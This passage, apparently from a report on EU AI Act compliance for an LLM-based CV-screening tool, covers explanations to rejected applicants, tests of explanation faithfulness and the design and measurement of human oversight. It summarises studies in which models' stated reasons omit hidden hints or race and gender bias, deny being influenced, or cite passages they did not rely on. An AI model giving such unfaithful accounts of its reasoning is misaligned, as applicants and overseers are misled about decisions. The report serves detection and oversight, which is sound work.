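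The wording as a whole fits better with a duty to provide usable information than with a requirement that every high-risk system be interpretable. Article 13 states that transparency is meant to let deployers interpret the system's *output*. The instructions have to cover a system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every such system had to be interpretable. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, also sets out what suppliers of AI models owe builders of high-risk systems. The legislators would hardly have written that rule for general-purpose models if it were unlawful to use those models in such systems.

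Even on this reading, the builder must provide information good enough for a recruiter to notice when a score deserves no weight, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of what actually happened to the applicant's data. A plausible explanation written by the model may not describe that accurately. If the builder cannot provide a true account, it should narrow what the tool does, for example by having the model extract qualifications and ordinary code calculate the score.

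### Answering a rejected applicant

Suppose the applicant with 64 points applied for a payroll job and asks why she heard nothing. The employer might write:

> We used software to score all 200 applications against the job description. Yours scored 64 out of 100. Our recruiters read only applications that scored 70 or more, so nobody read yours. The software did not recognise your Portuguese accounting diploma because the table we use to compare qualifications did not include it. We scored your application five more times with the diploma recognised, and each score was between 72 and 74. A recruiter will now read your application.

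The letter explains the tool's role and the main reason for the result, and shows what would have changed it. It also reveals a mistake that the employer can correct. Almost everything in it comes from records and reruns, so the employer does not have to trust the model's own description of its reasons. It can write such a letter only if the builder has supplied the following:

| What the employer has to explain | What the builder has to supply |
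|---|---|
| What the tool did | A short description of each step, in words an applicant understands |
| Whether a person was involved | A record of which CVs recruiters opened and which decisions they changed |
| The result | The score, the threshold at the time and the model version |
| Which data the tool used | The text it extracted from the CV and any entries it looked up |
| What counted against the applicant | The criteria in the prompt, and reasons only if the builder has checked that they are true |
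| What would have changed the result | A way to alter one detail and rerun the CV several times on the same version |

The last item works only until the supplier retires the pinned version, after which nobody can rerun the original decision. Under the GDPR, the employer normally has one month to answer, while Article 86 sets no deadline. The builder should keep the records for as long as applicants can realistically ask, within the limits of data protection law. The six months that Article 19 prescribes for logs is only a minimum.

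A reviewer can test all this without knowing about language models. She picks ten rejected applicants at random and asks the employer to explain each decision in a letter, using only what the builder has supplied. She then compares the letters with the logs. If all ten letters would fit any applicant, the employer cannot yet meet its duty, and the builder has probably not met its own.

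## Producing explanations and checking that they are true of the system

The reasons that the CV tool writes beside each score may not match whatever produced the score, because the model generates them like any other text, one likely word after another. An employer that copies them into a rejection letter could therefore give the applicant a false explanation.

The reasons a model writes can influence its score only if it writes them before the score. Even then, everything else in the request, including the applicant's name, can also influence the score.

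An explanation can be incomplete or unsound, in the terms of *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026), and the two faults need different tests. Suppose the tool writes "no payroll experience" to explain an applicant's score. If the applicant's age also lowered the score, the explanation is incomplete. If the lack of payroll experience had no effect on the score, the explanation is unsound.

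### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Researchers usually plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for instance by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models followed such patterns, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

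Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

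Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning disclosed the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. The disclosure rate also varied by hint. It was 79% for a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, while Anthropic had found 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible changes to the model. So a builder can't treat a published figure as its own tool's error rate.

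Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. This matters particularly for the CV tool because recruiters see the final answer, and a builder may not have access to the full notes.

Asking the model a follow-up question does not solve the problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although the hints had demonstrably changed their answers.

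Hiring experiments show the same problem without artificial hints. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11%. Its decision changed with the signal for 63 CVs, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. The bias was also easy to miss, because it was close to zero with a simple prompt and appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10%.

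### The case for the model's own explanations

Written reasons still carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A second model saw one case and the first model's answer, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

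gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, which suggests that they contain information an outsider could not infer.

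Mayne and colleagues also criticise hint tests, because newer models follow planted hints less often, so the tests measure very little. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, for example when the hint leads the model to a sound argument that then determines the answer. The objection is weaker against the hiring experiments, where the only difference between two CVs was a signal of race or gender.

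Even in the favourable study, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. An average gain does not show whether the reasons given to a particular applicant are true. The CV tool's explanations are a good source of hypotheses about why an applicant was rejected, but the firm has to test them before an employer sends them to anyone.

The newest models still need such tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggests its reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. Anthropic's internal scores still show some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so a builder can't get this evidence from its supplier's documentation.

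### Changing one input at a time

The most direct method over an API is to change one detail and compare the results, as the firm already does to test for bias. This shows if that detail affects the decision, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that affect a model's decisions but are rarely mentioned in its reasoning. One language model read 30 sample inputs and proposed factors that might matter. Another wrote two versions of each input, one with the factor and one without. The researchers reported a factor if it significantly shifted the tested model's decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. In hiring, they found such effects for gender in five of seven models, all in favour of women. They also found them for names associated with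 Black applicants in five models. Most effects were 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, which the job did not require.

The firm can use the same statistics. Suppose it runs 1,000 CVs under two names. In 40 cases only the first name reaches the shortlist, and in 20 cases only the second does. McNemar's test compares these two counts, because random variation should produce about as many changes in each direction:

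(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

The value of 6.7 is above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, so the difference is significant if the firm tested only this factor. If it tested 20 factors, a simple correction raises the threshold to about 9.1, and the difference is no longer significant.

This test took 2,000 requests for one factor. Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of their requests by stopping early when a result was already clear or a factor seemed unlikely to produce one.

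Edits can mislead when they change more than the intended factor. Changing a first name, for example, may also change the applicant's apparent age or nationality. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their proposed factors because the edited versions changed something else. Single edits also miss combinations, such as a career gap that counts against an applicant only when the CV mentions children. The search can find only factors that a person or a model has proposed.

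### Removing passages

The firm can also remove one part of the request at a time, such as a job from the CV or an entry from the diploma table, and record how the score changes. If the CV has 12 parts and each version is run five times, this takes 65 requests per applicant, including those for the unchanged CV. A firm can afford this when answering a complaint, but doing it for every rejection is expensive.

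Some methods estimate the same effects from fewer runs. *SelfCite* (2025) describes ContextCite, which removes random combinations of sentences, measures how likely the original answer remains, and fits a simple model that gives each sentence a weight. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm whose number of requests depends on the precision wanted, not on the number of passages. Such methods usually need the probability of each generated token. Some commercial APIs provide it, and *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) used only those probabilities, although it had to run ContextCite locally. The CV tool can avoid this requirement because it outputs a numerical score, which the firm can compare directly.

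Removal underestimates the influence of any fact that appears twice. If an applicant mentions a payroll certificate in both the summary and the education section, deleting only one mention may not change the score. Removal may also leave an odd gap in the CV, and a lower score could then reflect the gap rather than the missing fact.

### Citing the source text

The tool could cite a line of the CV or the diploma table for each reason, so that a recruiter can check the line quickly. But *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement *and* the model relied on the passage to produce it.

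Models often fail the second condition. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it had answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model, and in the four larger models 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding the claims answered from memory. Trying to detect them by removing passages worked only slightly better, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

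Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited. On three Wikipedia-based question sets, the model then cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims, even though the original source was still available. The study used fairly small open models and factual questions, so the rates for a CV tool may differ.

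The firm can apply the substitution test to its diploma table. It changes an entry so that a Portuguese accounting diploma appears to match a lower qualification, then reruns the CVs of people who hold it. If the scores and reasons stay the same, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training, in which case an employer's letter attributing the result to the table would be wrong. The test takes a few dozen requests but covers only the entries that the firm alters, and a very implausible false entry may lead the model to disregard a table it would normally use.

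### What access to the weights would add

A firm that ran an open-weight model itself could look inside it. Three uses are relevant here:

- **Cheaper attribution.** According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), attention weights, which govern how a model draws on earlier text, can help predict the effect of removing a passage without a new run for each removal. Earlier methods of this kind worked well for some models and very badly for others.
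- **Telling memory from context.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), probes classified answers by whether they came from the model's memory or from the supplied text. Their accuracy fell when the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage.
- **Removing an influence.** Karvonen and Marks located the internal directions that correspond to race and gender and set them to a neutral value. Differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in all their tests. General test scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

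The last of these goes beyond what a builder can do over an API, because it can reduce the effect of a signal that nobody could delete from the CV, such as the name of a college. To use these methods, the firm would have to host the model itself, and it would still need to change inputs and observe the results.

### A check on 200 rejections

To find out how often the CV tool's stated reasons are true, the firm draws 200 rejected applications at random from its test data. In each, it corrects only the deficiency that the explanation names, for example by adding a missing licence. It then runs the original and corrected applications five times each on the same pinned version of the tool and takes the majority decision for each, to reduce the effect of chance.

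Suppose correcting the stated reason changes 130 of the 200 decisions. That is 65%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 72%. Two comparisons help interpret this figure.

The first is a harmless edit, such as an added line about a hobby. The firm needs it to measure how often the result would have changed anyway, as Khan and Bhuyan recommend for any test that edits an input. That rate is unlikely to be zero, because Chen and Xiao found that presentation alone can change screening decisions. If adding the hobby changes 10 decisions, the correction accounts for about 60 percentage points, not 65.

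The second comparison corrects a deficiency of similar importance that the explanation did not name, because an applicant with 68 points may pass after almost any improvement. If this correction changes 120 decisions, the tool's explanations hardly identify what mattered. If it changes 40, they are informative.

The 70 applicants who remain rejected may still have received true reasons. Suppose an applicant lacks both a required licence and enough experience, and either gap alone is enough for rejection. Correcting one gap leaves the applicant rejected because of the other, so when the reasons are tested one at a time, both appear to have no effect even though both are true.

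The firm can detect this by working backwards. It corrects *all* the deficiencies it can find, confirms that the applicant now passes, and then puts back only the one that the explanation named. If the tool rejects the applicant again, that deficiency was sufficient on its own. The results might look like this:

| Result for the stated reason | Rejections | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting it alone changes the decision | 130 | It made the difference, apart from a few chance changes |
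| Correcting it alone does not, but it causes a rejection when it is the only deficiency | 45 | It is true, but the applicant had other problems that would also have led to rejection |
| It changes the score clearly but not the decision in either test | 10 | It is partly true |
| It has no measurable effect in either test | 15 | It is probably false |

On these figures, an employer that copied the tool's reasons into its letters would give about one applicant in thirteen a reason that had no effect on the decision. For the 45 applicants in the second row, the reason would be true but unhelpful, because an applicant who obtained the licence would be rejected again. Their letters should name both deficiencies.

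Running the three edited versions and the original takes 4,000 requests, the same number as 20 vacancies with 200 applicants each, and the follow-up on the 70 adds a few hundred. Labour is likely to cost more, since correcting 400 deficiencies by hand at five minutes each takes about 33 hours.

The check detects unsound explanations but not incomplete ones. All 130 applicants in the first row might also have lost points for their age, and the table would not show it. The firm therefore also needs the paired edits described above to test factors that the explanations never mention. A reviewer can check the work by opening 20 of the edited CVs, confirming that only the named deficiency changed, and rerunning them.

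### Removing what the explanation leaves out

If too many explanations fail, the firm can change the tool so that its decisions depend only on what it discloses. Luo and colleagues propose a method that works over an API. After the main model answers and explains its answer, a second model lists the facts in the input and deletes those the explanation did not cite. The main model then answers again without seeing the original input. If the explanation did not mention the applicant's age, for example, the main model gives its second answer without being shown the age.

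In a test with planted hints, the method raised the correlation between how much a factor mattered and how often the explanation credited it from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. A simple instruction to ignore the hint was much less effective. The results were weaker on questions about social stereotypes, where the method halved the number of hidden factors for one model, from 12 to 6, but did not reduce it for a smaller model that credited different facts on each run.

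The method at least doubles the requests to the main model and depends on the second model to delete the right text. It also doesn't address stated reasons that had no effect. In hiring, an explanation of two or three sentences will leave out many legitimate qualifications, and the method would delete those too, so the firm would first have to ask for a complete list of reasons.

### Extracting facts and scoring them with a published rule

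A more thorough change is to take the scoring away from the model. The model extracts a few facts from each CV, and ordinary code applies a rule that the employer can show to every applicant. For the payroll job, the rule might be:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Payroll experience | 10 per year, up to 40 |
| Recognised accounting diploma | 20 |
| Experience with the employer's payroll software | 20 |
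| Working language of the office | 20 |

An applicant with two years' experience and the software and language skills scores 60 and misses the threshold of 70. The firm can explain this result exactly without asking the model for a reason. She received 20 of 40 points for experience and none for the diploma, and either one more year of experience or a recognised diploma would have been enough.

Luo and colleagues point out that splitting a task does not by itself exclude hidden influences. If the model chooses the sub-questions or writes the scoring program for each case, an applicant's name can affect those choices. The firm can prevent this by fixing one rule in advance for everyone. The name can still affect the extraction step, since the model might count an internship as payroll experience for one name and not for another. The firm should therefore define each fact narrowly and check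 the extracted facts with its paired edits.

Facts are also easier to check than reasons. The tool can store the CV line it took each fact from, and code can confirm that the line exists. Whether the model relied on that line matters less here, because if the CV states two years of payroll work, "two years" is correct however the model arrived at it. Omissions are harder to find because they leave no line to check. If the model extracts each of the four facts correctly 97% of the time, and errors are independent, only 89% of CVs will have all four right. Showing applicants the extracted facts and letting them correct mistakes would catch many of the remaining errors.

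A published rule can still be unfair. For example, a rule that awards points for years of experience favours people who never took time off to care for children. But the employer and the applicants can see the rule and argue about it, which they cannot do with a preference in a model's weights.

### Whether to avoid opaque models altogether

Some researchers would go further and keep opaque models out of such decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences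 predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

Simple models can be less accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict deaths from pneumonia, in which a neural network scored 0.86 and a standard simple model 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients, because a readable set of rules trained on the same data had revealed a dangerous pattern. The rules linked asthma to a *lower* risk of death, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there. The paper also presents a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones on pneumonia data.

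Both examples favour interpretable models, but they use tables of facts, and a CV is free text. Coverage is therefore the stronger objection for the CV tool. Someone who ran the payroll of a family shop for ten years without the job title might score zero under the rule, while a language model or a recruiter would recognise the experience. Young makes a similar point about methods that translate a question into a program, which make the reasoning checkable but do not extend to open-ended problems that resist translation.

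The firm can measure the loss of accuracy on its own 1,000 reference applications. Suppose the published rule matches the recruiter panel on 85% of them and the language model's scores match it on 87%. The rule would make 20 more errors per 1,000 applications but still exceed the firm's 84% minimum. For a payroll job, that loss is acceptable in exchange for explanations that are true by construction, especially if recruiters read the CVs that the rule handles badly. For a job such as copywriter, where much of the evidence is in the writing itself, a short rule may fall well below the minimum. The firm could then have the model organise the applications and leave the scoring to people, or keep the model's scores and pay for regular checks of its explanations.

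## Designing human oversight and measuring whether it works

The CV tool's decisions differed from the recruiter panel's on 13% of the test applications, so it will reject some people it should have shortlisted. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, which should catch such errors. But experiments show that people who review AI advice often miss them, so the builder needs to measure how many of the tool's errors recruiters catch.

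### What the builder must provide

Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the builder has met the other requirements. A recruiter's review therefore does not excuse poor accuracy that the builder could have fixed.

The builder can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The firm behind the CV tool controls the screen, so it can display rejected CVs and make the tool easy to overrule. Only the employer can give recruiters enough time and the authority to disagree with a manager. Article 14 does not rank the two kinds of measure, but Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A builder would therefore struggle to justify hiding rejected CVs and relying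 on a manual that tells recruiters to look for them.

The text in Osborne Clarke lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability | How the CV tool could support it | How a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | A note of the languages and jobs tested, and an alert when the share of rejections is unusual | Ask a recruiter which CVs the tool handles badly |
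| Stay aware of automation bias | Some CVs appear without a score, and recruiters later see which errors they missed | Plant known errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | The range of scores over several runs, and the CV line behind each reason | Ask a recruiter what a score of 64 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Overruling takes no more clicks than accepting | Overrule a score and see whether the decision changes |
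| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | A pause button that keeps all applications open and sends no rejections | Press it in the middle of a run |

The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must separately confirm a match. For hiring and lending, the builder has to work out how much review is enough.

### What the employer must do

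Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system following the instructions for use. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the builder and the market surveillance authority.

The instructions for use connect the builder's duties to the employer's. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they follow the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify, because the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. This seems too generous to deployers. Article 26(3)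 leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that they will implement those measures.

Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger case when the instructions are vague. An employer told to "ensure appropriate human review" can claim to have complied whatever it does. The builder should instead specify which CVs someone must read, how long to allow and who may overrule the tool.

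Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring tools must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how they will implement the oversight measures. Ordinary private employers do not have this duty. A builder of lending tools can therefore expect its customers to ask for precise instructions.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

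Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates had similar qualifications; two were White and two belonged to another racial group. The fifth had a CV written for a different job. Participants completed one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations.

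Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. When the bias was milder, modelled on how real language models rank CVs, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them, so a warning about automation bias is unlikely to be enough.

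The experiment may overstate how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. Participants came from an online panel, and because the four main candidates were similarly qualified, following the AI did not mean choosing a weaker one. On the other hand, the researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

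Professionals did not do much better in an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, and the researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

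Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against them. This happened even though participants overruled the AI very often, choosing an applicant it had graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time. The Commission's own summary of the study concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

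Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could look at an AI's recommended candidates before searching the CV database. When they did both, their lists of candidates were fairer by gender than those produced by recruiters or the AI alone. Recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, so jobs with and without them may have differed in other ways. The portal also hid names, photos and gender. The recruiters who used the recommendations still ran their own searches and viewed an average of 106 CVs per job, rather than just approving the AI's list.

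A more accurate tool can also make its reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. So a builder that improves its tool can't assume recruiters will still catch the same share of errors.

### Whether explanations help

Even true explanations may not help reviewers notice errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, and recent experiments have indeed produced mixed results.

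In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised this to 47.5% and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians were more persuaded by a language model's answer when they thought a cited source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The physicians answered medical questions first alone and then with the model. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92% of cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, but in only 35% if they thought one did. They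 adopted correct advice in 77% of cases when they thought a source supported it and in 34% when they thought none did.

The difference may partly reflect how easily people could check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, while judging a medical source takes time and expertise. In the CV tool, a recruiter can check "no payroll licence" against the CV in seconds but cannot check "limited leadership potential" at all. The builder should show reasons that a recruiter can verify, next to the relevant lines of the CV.

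More information on the screen does not necessarily help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when using the richest interface than when using the plainest. They followed more of the correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode less of the incorrect advice (35.4% against 43.8%).

Builders should be wary of choosing a design because users like it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research which found that features that make people stop and think can reduce over-reliance, but that users rate them less favourably. Recruiters who are asked which screen they prefer may well choose the one on which they miss more errors.

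### Choosing how recruiters review the scores

Suppose a vacancy attracts 200 applicants and the tool performs as it did in the firm's test. It shortlists 48 people and rejects 152, of whom 14 belong on the shortlist. Reading all 152 rejected CVs at two minutes each would take about five hours, which is much of the time the employer bought the tool to save.

Reading a random sample of 30 takes one hour, but the sample will contain only about three of the 14. Reading the CVs just below the threshold is more efficient because, based on the firm's earlier figures, about 15 applicants will score from 65 to 69 and three of them will be suitable. But a missing diploma can lower a score by far more than five points, so the employer also needs the random sample to find errors among lower scores.

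Reviewing a sample may satisfy Article 14 but not data protection law. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes the AI Act's requirement of effective supervision from the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which is naturally read as requiring a person to take part in each decision. If recruiters read 45 of the rejected CVs, no person has taken part in the decisions on the other 107 applicants. Unless recruiters spend about three and a half more hours reading those CVs, the employer needs one of the GDPR's grounds for automated decisions.

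The evidence does not settle whether reviewers should judge a case before they see the AI's output. The Danish recruiters saw the recommendations first, and their lists were the fairest. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians received an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians with conventional resources. For the CV tool, the builder can hide the scores of the randomly sampled CVs until the recruiter has decided. This adds little work and produces a judgement the score cannot have influenced.

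Recruiters also need real authority to overrule the tool. Participants whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. Accepting the tool's score becomes the easier choice if a recruiter needs a manager's approval only to overrule it.

Individual review cannot reveal every problem. A recruiter who reads a few dozen CVs is unlikely to notice that the tool marks down older applicants by a few points on average. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends several layers of oversight. In the CV tool, recruiters would correct individual decisions, the builder would look for patterns across many vacancies, and a compliance officer at the employer could order changes or suspend use. The recruiter needs a named contact for problems that affect more than one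 applicant.

In the instructions for use, these choices might read:

> Before you send any rejections, a recruiter must read every CV that scored 65 to 69 and 30 randomly chosen CVs that scored lower. The tool shows the scores of the random CVs only after the recruiter has judged them. Allow at least two minutes per CV. Recruiters may overrule any score without a manager's approval. If they overrule more than six of the 30, pause the vacancy and contact us.

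This takes about 90 minutes per vacancy, apart from the shortlist and any further reading that the GDPR requires.

### When the system is an agent

Suppose the builder turns the tool into an agent that screens applicants, sends rejections and books interviews. If the agent handles 600 applications an hour, a recruiter who reads 30 an hour cannot keep up. If someone checks its work only at the end of an eight-hour day, the agent may have acted on 4,800 applications before anyone notices a fault.

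Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 fits AI agents poorly. An automatic shutdown works only if the builder can predict which events should trigger it, but an agent may face situations nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's actions requires an earlier safe state to return to, but a rejected job applicant, for example, may already have accepted another job. Close supervision also removes some of the reason for using an agent.

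These are good reasons to limit what the agent may do alone. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's autonomy and contains no exemption for systems that are too fast to supervise. The builder can control the agent's permissions even if it cannot predict its behaviour:

- The agent may draft rejections, but they wait 24 hours and go out only after a recruiter has done the required checks and released them.
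- It may propose interview times freely, since a recruiter can easily change them.
- It pauses by itself after a set number of actions or when the share of rejections leaves its usual range.
- After a pause, the screen lists every action already taken, so that a recruiter can correct the unfinished cases.

These limits slow the agent down, but they give people time to act on an error before it reaches the applicant. Few studies have measured how well people oversee agents, so a builder should test these controls with its own users before relying on them.

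### Planting known errors

To measure oversight, the firm gives recruiters outputs whose correct answers it already knows. It takes 460 applications from its reference set, 400 that the tool judged correctly and 60 that it got wrong. The firm keeps the error rate at 13%, as in normal use, because recruiters may search harder if errors are unusually common. The recruiters work with the ordinary screen and time limits. They know that the firm runs such tests, but not which outputs are wrong. The test uses old applications, so no real applicant loses a job because of a planted error.

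Suppose the recruiters catch 33 of the 60 errors, a catch rate of 55%. If they caught the same share in normal use, the error rate would fall from 13% to about 6%:

13% × (1 − 0.55) = 5.85%

But recruiters also overrule some correct outputs. If they do this for 20 of the 400, or 5%, they add new errors:

5.85% + 87% × 0.05 = 10.2%

Oversight then reduces the error rate by less than three percentage points. If recruiters overruled more than about 8% of correct outputs, they would add more errors than they removed.

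Because the test is small, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 42% to 68%. It should be wider still if only a few recruiters reviewed all the cases, since some people are more careful than others. The firm can narrow it by planting more errors and involving more recruiters.

The calculation also assumes that recruiters look at every output. In the firm's test of 1,000 applications, the tool wrongly rejected 70 people and wrongly shortlisted 60. Recruiters who open only the shortlist can't catch any of the 70 wrongful rejections. Even if they catch 55% of the 60 people wrongly shortlisted and overrule no correct outputs, 97 errors remain, an error rate of 9.7%.

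The firm should therefore plant both kinds of error in their usual proportions and report the detection rate for each. Of the 60 planted errors, 32 would be wrong rejections and 28 wrong shortlistings. If recruiters caught 12 of the wrong rejections and 21 of the wrong shortlistings, the overall detection rate would still be 55%, but the rate for suitable applicants who were wrongly rejected would be only 38%.

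Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare tests of this kind with checklists. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that recruiters have had training, but not that they catch errors. Testing with people provides evidence of whether they do, but it is expensive and requires expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) offers checks that could go on such a list, such as whether operators can intervene when necessary and whether the organisation has documented its oversight mechanisms.

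The builder could sensibly run a planted-error test before release with recruiters from several employers, and large employers could repeat it with their own staff. At two minutes per case, reviewing the 460 applications once takes about 15 hours, which a small firm can manage. The European standard on oversight is still a draft, and the Act sets no minimum catch rate, so the builder has to choose one before the test and justify it.

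### Why the override rate proves little

Many employers can easily count how often recruiters overrule the tool. A low rate might mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. The rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule. Very different combinations can produce the same result:

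| Situation | Tool's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overruled (*f*) | Override rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| CV tool, reviewers who barely look | 13% | 10% | 0.8% | 2% | 12.4% |
| CV tool, reviewers from the planted-error test | 13% | 55% | 5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| CV tool, reviewers who overrule at random | 13% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% |

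A high override rate doesn't show that oversight works either. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was correct in more than two thirds of those cases. The override rate is still a useful warning. If it suddenly falls to zero, recruiters may have stopped checking, and the employer should find out why.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

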